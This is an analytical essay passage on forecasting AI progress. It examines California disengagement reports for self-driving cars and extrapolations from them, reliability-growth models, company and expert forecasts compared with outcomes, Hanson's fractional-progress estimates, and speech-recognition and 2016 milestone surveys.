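The table gives the average distance between disengagements for Waymo and Cruise. Each reporting year ends in November, and the first also includes the last months of 2014. Figures from 2018 onwards are rounded.

| Year | Waymo's test miles | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,332 | 1,244 | 2 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 5,128 | 65 |
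| 2017 | 352,545 | 5,596 | 1,250 |
| 2018 | 1.3 million | 11,000 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 1.5 million | 13,000 | 12,000 |
| 2020 | 0.6 million | 30,000 | 29,000 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 8,000 | 42,000 |
| 2022 | 2.9 million | 17,000 | 96,000 |

Both companies improved greatly up to 2020, but Delphi's average fell from 41 miles in the first report to about 18 in the second.

After 2020 the figures become misleading. Waymo's average fell by almost three-quarters in 2021, when it greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, where driving is harder than in the suburbs. Cruise had a far better figure than Waymo in 2022, but lost its permits for driverless cars the next year after a serious crash. A participant in the forum discussion *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, started by calvinfo, gives about 10,000 miles for Waymo in 2024 and 28,000 for Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. Waymo's figure was no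 better than in 2018, although by 2024 it was selling driverless rides in several cities. The reports no longer counted its commercial driving, so they covered only the cars and places it was still testing.

### Extrapolating to the human crash rate

The average driver's crash rate is an obvious human benchmark. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, gives a US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. In early 2018, a forecaster could have used Waymo's first three reports to estimate when its cars would drive that far between disengagements. The estimates in the next table are based on the distance between disengagements growing by a constant percentage each year.

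| Reports used | Growth per year | First year above 526,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | 312% | 2020 |
| 2015 to 2017 | 112% | 2023 |
| 2016 and 2017 | 9% | 2070 |

A straight line through the first two reports does not reach the target until the 2150s. The count of Waymo's disengagements in 2016 is also slightly uncertain. The tables use 124, from Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, but Banerjee and colleagues give 123. Using 123 moves the last date from 2070 to 2075.

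The calculation compares disengagements with crashes, so a better curve would not fix it. Most disengagements end safely, and many crashes happen without one, for instance when another driver hits a test car from behind. The two rates can also move in different directions. Between Waymo's first and second reporting periods, disengagements became four times rarer, but crashes rose from 9 to 16, or from one every 47,000 miles to one every 40,000. There were 38 disengagements per crash in the first period and 8 in the second, so the human crash rate could correspond to 14,000 or 68,000 miles per disengagement, depending on the period used.

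Crash rates are also difficult to compare. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that people were 15 to 4,000 times less likely to crash than self-driving cars over the same distance. The upper figure comes from Cruise, which had driven only about 10,000 miles. Companies had to report every collision, however slight, while the human figure included only crashes that someone had reported. Kalra and Paddock note that Google's cars had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles up to 2015, but only four were serious enough to require a report to the DMV. That is one every 325,000 miles, not far from the human rate, but four crashes are too few to establish a rate.

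### Models of the trend

Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, described the frequency and causes of disengagements from 2014 to 2017. They called the companies' data fragmented and pointed out several shortcomings in the rules. Favarò and other colleagues had earlier found that accidents rose in proportion to the distance driven, with no sign that the accident rate was falling.

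To look for a trend across companies, Banerjee and colleagues plotted each car's disengagements per mile against the total distance driven, with both on logarithmic scales, and found a strong negative correlation of −0.87. Part of this must reflect differences between companies, since Waymo had driven the furthest and had the lowest rate. But the median rate for Waymo's own cars also fell nearly eightfold over three years. The team saw no sign that any company's rate was approaching zero.

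Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, tried an established method from software engineering. Programmers find faults when a program fails, and each repair makes further failures rarer. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate λ falls exponentially with the number of failures found so far, μ:

λ = λ0 × e^(−θμ)

Here λ0 is the starting rate and θ describes how much each failure teaches. After τ miles, the expected number of failures is

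μ = (1/θ) × ln(1 + λ0θτ)

Substituting this into the first formula and inverting it gives a simpler result:

miles per disengagement = 1/λ0 + θτ

The distance between disengagements therefore grows linearly with miles driven. A curve through Waymo's totals at the end of 2015 (341 disengagements) and 2017 (528) gives a starting distance of about 390 miles and a θ of 0.0059, so every 1,000 miles of testing adds about 6 miles to the distance between disengagements. Reaching 526,000 miles between disengagements would take 89 million miles of testing, or about 250 years at Waymo's 2017 pace in California. The constant-percentage curve fitted to the same three years reaches that distance in 2023. The forecasts differ because improvement depends on time in the constant-percentage curve and on miles driven in this one.

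Merkel ran a back-test by fitting the model to the first two-thirds of the monthly data and predicting the rest. Waymo had somewhat more disengagements than predicted and Cruise had fewer, but both stayed broadly consistent with the model. An S-shaped model fitted the full data worse and could not plausibly fit the first two-thirds. The test was fairly easy to pass, because the model was predicting a running total that already included most of Waymo's disengagements. Merkel also warned that Waymo was learning from simulations and from driving in Arizona, neither of which appeared in the California mileage.

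Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight models of this kind to Waymo's first 528 disengagements in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). After each disengagement, they predicted the distance to the next one and compared the prediction with the actual distance. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its past errors brought the predictions much closer together, with medians of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

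The team considered such models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for judging safety. A software update might suddenly make a car much worse, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure. Later research has made a similar distinction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the California data to study reliability growth but defines a disengagement as an exit from automated mode, not a crash. In *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, Skokan and Mareček (2025) found that disengagements fell even though the cars drove farther, but doubted that the reports were a reliable measure of progress.

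### How many miles would prove safety

Kalra and Paddock asked how far cars would have to drive to demonstrate safety directly, without using disengagements. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has reliability R, the chance of completing a mile without a fatal crash, then its chance of completing n such miles in a row is R^n. To show with confidence C that it is at least this reliable, it needs

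n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first formula requires about 4 million miles without an injury.

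The calculation assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, which Merkel thought very unlikely. It also leaves out what engineers know about the car before the test starts. Zhao and colleagues included such knowledge as a prior probability. If assessors are already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million. The weakness of the lower figure is that it depends on the 90% confidence, and the team acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to justify confidence that strong.

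Companies could not have known from road tests in the 2010s when their self-driving cars would have a lower death rate than human drivers. All of California's test cars together drove only 1.1 million miles in the first two reporting periods.

### What companies forecast

Company leaders nevertheless predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012, at the ceremony where California's governor signed the law permitting road tests, that he expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. The table compares this and other well-known forecasts with what happened.

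| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google, 2012: available to ordinary people within five years | Waymo launched a paid service in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013: several self-driving models by 2020 | None on sale by then |
| Ford, 2016: driverless cars in commercial ride services in 2021, in large numbers | None; Argo AI, which was developing the system, shut down in 2022 |
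| Tesla, 2016: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not done by then |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo provided over half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
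| Tesla, 2019: more than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | A small service opened in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

All seven forecasts were too early, though Google's error was small if driverless service in one city counts. As with the chess forecasts, people remember the striking ones, and these companies also wanted to impress investors and recruit engineers. None of the forecasts came with a published trend that an outsider could check.

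The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered such claims with dated predictions of his own, which he published on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed every January since. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to hype about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area.

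This was a useful correction to the companies' dates but appears to have been too pessimistic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), sceptics felt vindicated after authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets in 2023. That order applied to Cruise. Waymo kept operating, and its passengers choose their own destinations. The forum participant who gave the 2024 disengagement figures accuses Brooks of "rules lawyering" for not counting Waymo's cars as self-driving because people occasionally help them. As with translation parity, how well the forecast scores depends on the definition used. Brooks has a point about the help, but most readers in 2018 would probably have understood "driverless" to mean that nobody was in the driver's seat.

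### Why the reports and forecasts misled people

Rare events explain much of the delay. Engineers can find and fix common failures quickly, but an unusual one may occur only once in a million miles. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. No realistic amount of test driving would produce many cases like that. Driverless cars still encounter new situations, as in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's streets because a power cut had put out the traffic lights.

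The choice of routes affected the reports more than the cars themselves did. A company's average could rise if it drove on easy roads and fall if it moved to a harder city. Merkel notes that Waymo was shifting much of its testing to Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose disengagements or accidents. Moving either the easy or the hard miles out of California would have changed the state's figures even if the software stayed the same.

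Companies also had a reason to report few disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the counts to argue that the cars were not ready for roads without human supervision. Companies disliked the reporting, and Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes the head of one San Francisco developer calling the reports "woefully inadequate". Merkel warned that if regulators used disengagements as a condition for approval, companies might tell drivers not to intervene in marginal situations, which would improve the score but make tests more dangerous. Nobody has shown how often companies did this. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes an analysis of reports from 2014 to 2019 in which drivers started more than 80% of disengagements, and manual takeovers rose slightly over time. This suggests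 that companies did not suppress such takeovers on a large scale.

Regulation probably explains little of the delay up to 2021. California allowed tests without a driver from April 2018, and Arizona was more permissive, yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public there until 2020. Regulators had more influence later. After the October 2023 crash, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the car dragging a pedestrian. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi service in 2024.

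Besides a car that drives well, a driverless taxi service needs a supply of vehicles, depots, maps of each new area, remote staff, and procedures for police and firefighters. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the state to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially across the city. It cited emergency calls about stationary driverless cars that had blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. Stationary cars may not raise the crash rate, but a city cannot accept thousands of them. The work of building a service around the car seems the best explanation for why forecasts of large fleets were wrong, since Waymo had driverless cars on the road years before it had many customers.

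### Waymo's driverless record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The comparison comes from Waymo, but it now covers enough miles that chance is an unlikely explanation. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 200 injuries over the same distance. The total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but they required those miles to be free of deaths and the car to stay unchanged. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even zero deaths would be weak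 evidence of a large improvement.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions because Waymo constantly changes its cars, so today's car may differ from the one that drove many of the miles. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, since remote staff can help when the cars get stuck.

The record covers mostly city streets, and is a poorer guide to roads where Waymo has less experience. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and began gradually restoring them in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred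 Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again stopped freeway rides in every city.

Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. Regulators were still concerned, and reasonably so, because a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed can kill someone the first time it happens. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, and its service on city streets continued.

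Driverless taxis are common in parts of San Francisco in 2026 but not in most of the country, so whether a 2018 forecast that they would be common by now was right depends on the place. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which means that in about 47 minutes they drive as many miles as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a driver.

### The end of disengagement reports

In April 2026 California adopted rules that replace disengagement reports. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes what companies must report instead:

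| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive it, on the spot or remotely, or someone to retrieve it |
| Hard braking, during tests only | Deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, cutting speed by 3 metres per second or more, where the limit is at least 35 miles an hour |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the car from driving reliably |
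| Crashes | The same information that federal rules require |
| Distance | All miles driven |

These requirements, except the one on hard braking, also apply to commercial services, which closes the largest gap in the old reports. The DMV had previously learned of immobilised cars only from news and social media. The braking rule has a fixed physical threshold, so companies have less room to interpret it than they had with disengagements. However, a car in heavy traffic will still brake harder and more often than one on an empty road.

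The change also breaks the series, as happened in speech recognition when researchers moved to new tasks, and forecasters will need several years of new reports before they can fit a trend. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed over the ten years to 2036. The new reports will include interventions after a car breaks down or is immobilised, but apparently not the routine advice that remote staff give to moving cars.

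## Estimates by researchers of how far their subfield had come

Many subfields of AI, such as reasoning by analogy, never had a long series of scores like those for chess or image recognition. In the August 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, proposed asking experienced researchers to estimate the trend instead. After a conference on probability in AI, he guessed that this area had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other people there with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

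An answer like this is called a fractional-progress estimate. If a subfield covered a fraction f of the distance in T years and continues at the same speed, then

years remaining = T / f − T

If a subfield had come 5% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, the rest would take another 380 years at the same rate (20 / 0.05 − 20). If it had come 10% of the way, the rest would take 180. Hanson concluded that, at the current rate of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

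### The answers Hanson collected

Hanson kept putting the question to experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017. The table applies the formula to their answers.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years remaining | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | Steady |
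| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | 80 | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
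| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | 380 | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 | – |

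Hanson wanted people to judge each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. With hindsight, anyone can define an area that has progressed greatly, such as web search, and a survey of areas chosen that way would make AI progress look faster than it was. Grace preferred competitions to histories assembled afterwards for the same reason.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Faltings and Kautz thought that programs for constraint satisfaction, which means finding values that meet a list of conditions, had passed human level two decades before. Rossi, whose subject sounds nearly the same, thought it had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Cardie and Kautz gave figures for language that differ by a factor of two, which puts human-level language in 2093 or 2196. Differences in wording may explain some of this disagreement, since AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*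 (2015) notes that Hanson probably did not word the question the same way each time.

### The same question in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked the question more carefully in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, or 21% of those invited. Most of the paper concerns forecasts of when machines would reach particular milestones. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the question about past progress, which went to a subset of respondents. These researchers named the area they had worked in longest and how long they had worked in it. They then considered three levels of progress: where the area stood when they started (A), where it stood now (B), and where software would have roughly human ability at the area's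 tasks (C). They estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) converted both sets of answers into years from 2020 by subtracting the time that had passed since each person answered.

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
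| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Broad fields, such as "machine learning" | 69 (as reported) | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow fields, such as robotics | 70 (as reported) | 44 | 2064 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

The groups with under and over ten years of experience add up to 107, as they should. The broad and narrow groups add up to 139, so at least one of those counts must be wrong. The 69 may have been copied from the under-ten-years group. The medians could still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on the 12-year difference between them. That difference is also odd, because human-level machine learning in general seems to require human-level performance in the narrower areas too.

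AI Impacts also left out four answers of 100% or more, because it wanted to know how much progress remained. If human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, subfields that have already reached it should count as zero years away. Leaving them out makes the forecast slightly too late, though four answers out of 111 can't change it much.

### Why experience made such a difference

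Hanson suggested in an email to AI Impacts that his forecasts were longer because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same filter to the 2016 survey raises its median from 36 years to 142, which accounts for a large part of the gap. But the 142 is very imprecise because only eight people remain after filtering. A 93% confidence range for the true median runs from the second-lowest of their answers to the second-highest.

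The formula may create much of the difference between the forecasts of new and experienced researchers. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years. Someone with six years' experience would have to answer about 13% to produce a forecast of 36 years from 2020, because 6 / 0.13 − 6 − 4 ≈ 36. Someone with twenty years' experience would have to answer about 12% to produce a forecast of 142 years. If these examples are typical, new and experienced researchers gave nearly the same percentage, and the formula turned it into very different dates.

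One possible reason is that most of the progress was recent, so everyone had seen the same few good years. AI Impacts favours this explanation but also suggests that newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen. Another possibility is that people who have no real way to measure how far their subfield has come pick a modest percentage, whatever period the question covers. In that case the answers contain very little information about the speed of progress.

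General pessimism among older researchers does not seem to be the cause. Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict people's direct forecasts of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey also found no significant effect of experience on such forecasts.

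### Small percentages and constant speed

Because the calculation divides by the expert's answer, small differences between low answers change the result a lot. A 5% answer from 2012 produces Hanson's median of 372 years (400 − 20 − 8). If the middle person had said 10%, the median would have been 172. Lowering an answer from 5% to 4% adds 100 years, while lowering it from 50% to 49% adds less than one. Five of Hanson's experts gave exactly 5%, which looks like a round number for "not much", and probably none of them could have told 5% from 8%.

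The assumption of constant speed matters even more. Suppose a subfield has been moving at v percentage points a year, and from now on its speed doubles every ten years. The distance it covers in the next t years is

v × (10 / ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1)

A subfield that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years has v = 0.25% a year. With this acceleration, it finishes the other 95% in 48 years, compared with 380 at a constant rate. One that covered only 1% takes 71 years, compared with 1,980. A fivefold disagreement about past progress therefore moves the finish date by only 23 years.

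Many of the researchers reported acceleration. In the 2016 survey, 67% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. Most respondents in 2023 also reported faster progress in the second half. Half of a six-year career is only three years, so either survey alone could have reflected a temporary burst, but similar results seven years apart make that less likely. Neither survey measured how much faster progress had become, so the answers can't be used to calculate a doubling time for the formula.

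In Hanson's own sample, all the reports of steady progress date from 2012, and all four reports of acceleration came between 2014 and 2016. Kelley, Kautz and Legault each placed the acceleration in the previous two to five years, after neural networks had begun to win at image recognition. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) mentions only one report of acceleration, apparently because nobody revised it when the other three arrived.

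The extrapolation also assumes that progress will continue at a constant speed. The 2016 questionnaire told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years and asked how much less progress they would have expected if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less. If the speed of past progress depended on that fall in cost, sustaining it for 372 years would require computing to become about 20^37, or 10^48, times cheaper, which is far beyond any physical limit. If the fall in cost stops, progress will presumably slow, so there is no good reason to expect four centuries of progress at the pace of 1992 to 2012. The researchers surveyed evidently thought that computing mattered a great deal, although a defender of the method could argue that AI lacks ideas more than computing power.

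### What the distance is a distance to

The percentages also depend on people knowing where human level is. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them, so the goal seems to move further away as the field advances. If a researcher estimates that a subfield has covered 20% of the distance and then learns that the whole distance is twice as long, the same achievements become 10%. Hanson's rule about using old definitions keeps the subject the same, but people's idea of what human ability in that subject involves can still change.

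Even accurate dates for every subfield would not give a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but acknowledged that a few subfields might be enough, or that some important ones might not exist yet. The two surveys also covered different subfields. The 2016 survey went only to machine learning researchers, and nobody in it named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. The weakest part of AI Impacts' assumption is perhaps that it treats progress in each subfield as independent, because a single new method can advance many subfields at once, as neural networks did for speech, images and translation.

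### Hanson's defence

Hanson calls his method an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the record of past cases instead of a theory about what comes next. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he defended it against surveys in which researchers directly estimated 40 or 50 years. He argued that people thinking about something distant and abstract become overconfident and neglect messy details, while someone who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years remembers all the obstacles that remain. He compared this to the difference between asking people whether they will have a happy marriage, which they readily expect, and asking whether their current relationship will go well next week.

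He had some evidence that the direct forecasts were unreliable. The 2016 survey asked about two events that should be nearly the same, but the median researcher gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 40 years, and an even chance that they would be able to do every job within 90.

The fraction question in the 2016 survey is a problem for this defence. It also asked researchers about the past of their own area, but it produced a median of 36 years from 2020, the same as the direct question. Asking about concrete experience therefore does not by itself lead to long forecasts. AI Impacts had noted earlier that researchers know more about the past than the future, but that turning what they have seen into a fraction may be difficult and add errors.

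Hanson could reply that only the veterans' answers count, since he regards people with long and broad experience as the best judges of what remains, but their experience was mostly of older methods. He accepted in the interview that past progress is a poor guide if the "regime" changes, but argued that it had not changed. He thinks innovation comes mostly in many small steps, and that AlphaGo departed no further from the trend than earlier surprises in computing. If progress is that smooth, he said, human-level AI should take about as long as the average suggests, give or take 10%. His own respondents disagreed by far more than that, and by 2019 the speech and image records already showed that a new method could break a trend.

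### The estimates in 2026

The language estimates now look much too slow. Cardie's estimate of 20% implied human-level language in 2093, and it was the most optimistic answer for any subfield that had not already reached human level. By 2024 the best machine translations ranked above professional human ones in some WMT contests. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day, often from written instructions. Cardie and Kautz may have judged the previous twenty years fairly, but the error came from assuming that the next twenty would be similar. *My AI Opinions* describes AI going from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many domains, which no forecast that extrapolated from 5 or 10% at constant speed could have predicted.

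Dollar's estimate for robotics is harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but his estimate was about robotic hands, and driving involves no grasping. In 2023, researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within ten years, and to wire a new house in about 17 years. Those forecasts could be wrong, but they are far shorter than the two thousand years that Dollar's answer implies, and Dollar himself had noticed progress speeding up.

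Hanson does not seem to have revised the estimate. He added the last answer to his post in September 2017, and in the 2019 interview he still said human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several centuries. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continued.

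## Dates that researchers gave for milestones, and the outcomes

Converting the fractional-progress answers into dates required a formula that assumed constant speed. In other surveys, researchers estimated directly when particular milestones would occur, and these estimates can be used to check trend lines where both exist.

### Five surveys of speech researchers

In 1997 Roger Moore asked people at a speech recognition workshop to predict the year in which each of twelve statements would come true, or to answer "never". He repeated the survey at the same workshop every six years, adding new statements as the technology changed. The table gives the medians that Moore and Marxer report for the original twelve statements together, and for two of them separately. The first of these two is that recognisers are as accurate as the average human transcriber, and the second is that someone can talk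 to a machine by telephone for more than ten minutes without realising it isn't human.

| Survey | Respondents | Median, all twelve | Years ahead | "Never" | Average transcriber | Ten-minute chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | 2020 | 2050 |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 2030 | 2050 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 2035 | 2050 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 2030 | 2035 |
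| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 2030 | 2030 |

Participants in the 1997 workshop found the results surprisingly negative. They worried about how funding agencies might react and agreed not to publish them, so the results appeared only in 2005, together with those from 2003.

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In 2009 the dates for matching a transcriber ran from 2010 to 5000, and Moore and Marxer suspect that some answers were whimsical. Respondents also favored round numbers, and answers to the twelve statements peaked at 2050 in each of the first four surveys. The unchanging date for the telephone chat may therefore mean little more than "a long way off". About a third of respondents answered "never" to that statement until 2009, but only 5% did in 2015.

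Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had matched professional transcribers on the Switchboard telephone calls. Popular Science's *A Speech Recognition System Has Reached Human Parity* reported that the team had beaten its own target date by years. Measured against 2016, the median date forecast in 1997 was 4 years too late, the 2009 median was 19 years too late, and the 2015 median was 14 years too late.

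However, the people surveyed in 2021 still gave 2030, so most of them evidently didn't think that the Switchboard result met the milestone. The statement includes no test, and as Beaver argues, parity on Switchboard did not carry over to real applications. Miles Brundage had given a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved, and later marked his forecast false because of noisy, accented and overlapping speech. The oldest forecast was the most accurate whether the right date is that of the Switchboard result or 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper. If it is 2022, the 1997 median was two years early and the 2009 median was 13 years late.

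### Why the forecasts got worse before the gains

By 2009, error rates in recognizing conversational speech had stalled for years. In *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, Moore (2011) summed up the first three surveys by saying that people saw progress as slow and the future as generally no nearer than before. The 2009 survey found no correlation between optimism and time spent in the field, so years of experience don't explain the pessimism.

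Many respondents seem to have expected speech recognition to keep its standard methods. When asked when the field would abandon hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of speech sounds, they gave a median answer of 2040, and 41% said "never". For n-grams, which are tables of how often words follow one another, the median was 2100, and 47% said "never". By 2009 those shares had fallen only to 29% and 35%. Two years later, Microsoft's deep neural networks cut the error rate on the Switchboard benchmark by a third. The respondents may have been right about how slowly the old methods would improve, as Moore's projection of the data those methods needed suggests, but wrong about how long people would keep using them.

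Moore and Marxer think that the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing influence of deep learning restored confidence before the 2015 survey. People at the 2015 workshop knew about the new methods but moved the date for matching a transcriber only five years closer.

Respondents in 2003 were right to be more pessimistic than the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that people would create most text by speaking by 2009. Their median date was 2100. Other predictions failed for reasons that no one could have foreseen from trends in error rates. In 1997 the median date for automatic airline booking by telephone to become the norm was 2007. In 2015 the median was 2032, and 41% said "never", because people had started booking on the web.

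### Thirty-two milestones in the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which included the question about fractional progress, also asked about 32 narrow tasks. Each respondent received four at random. According to AI Impacts, a task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab would choose to.

Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves from both halves and found the year when the average reached 50%. The table shows some of the results. Its last column combines two gradings from 2023, described below.

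| Task | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance within 10 years | Combined forecast, years | Met by 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | 3 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 | 70% | 6 | No |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 | No |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 7 | 50% | 8 | No |
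| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 7 | 25% | 9.6 | Disputed |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical person | 10 | 65% | 7.8 | Yes |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 10 | 50% | 8.2 | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | 8.8 | No |
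| Equal the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% | 33.8 | No |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 50 | 5% | 43.4 | No |

Answers to the two forms of the question should match, but for some tasks they clearly don't. For the school essay, people who gave a year put the chance at 50% by 2023, while people who gave a probability put it at only 25% by 2026. Few people answered each form, because only 24 to 52 respondents saw any one task and they were split between the two.

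Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years, including assembling any Lego set, imitating a Taylor Swift song and outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres. Researchers are unlikely to have had separate reasons for giving such different tasks the same date. They may have used "ten years" as a general answer for anything that seemed difficult but not remote.

### Scoring the forecasts in 2023

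Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the answers of the half of respondents who had given years. Because "feasible" allowed a lab up to a year to do the work, he compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with the tasks publicly achieved by February 2023. He counted 10 tasks as achieved, while the forecasts implied about 9 by his rough estimate.

He also calculated a Brier score, which measures how far probabilities were from what happened:

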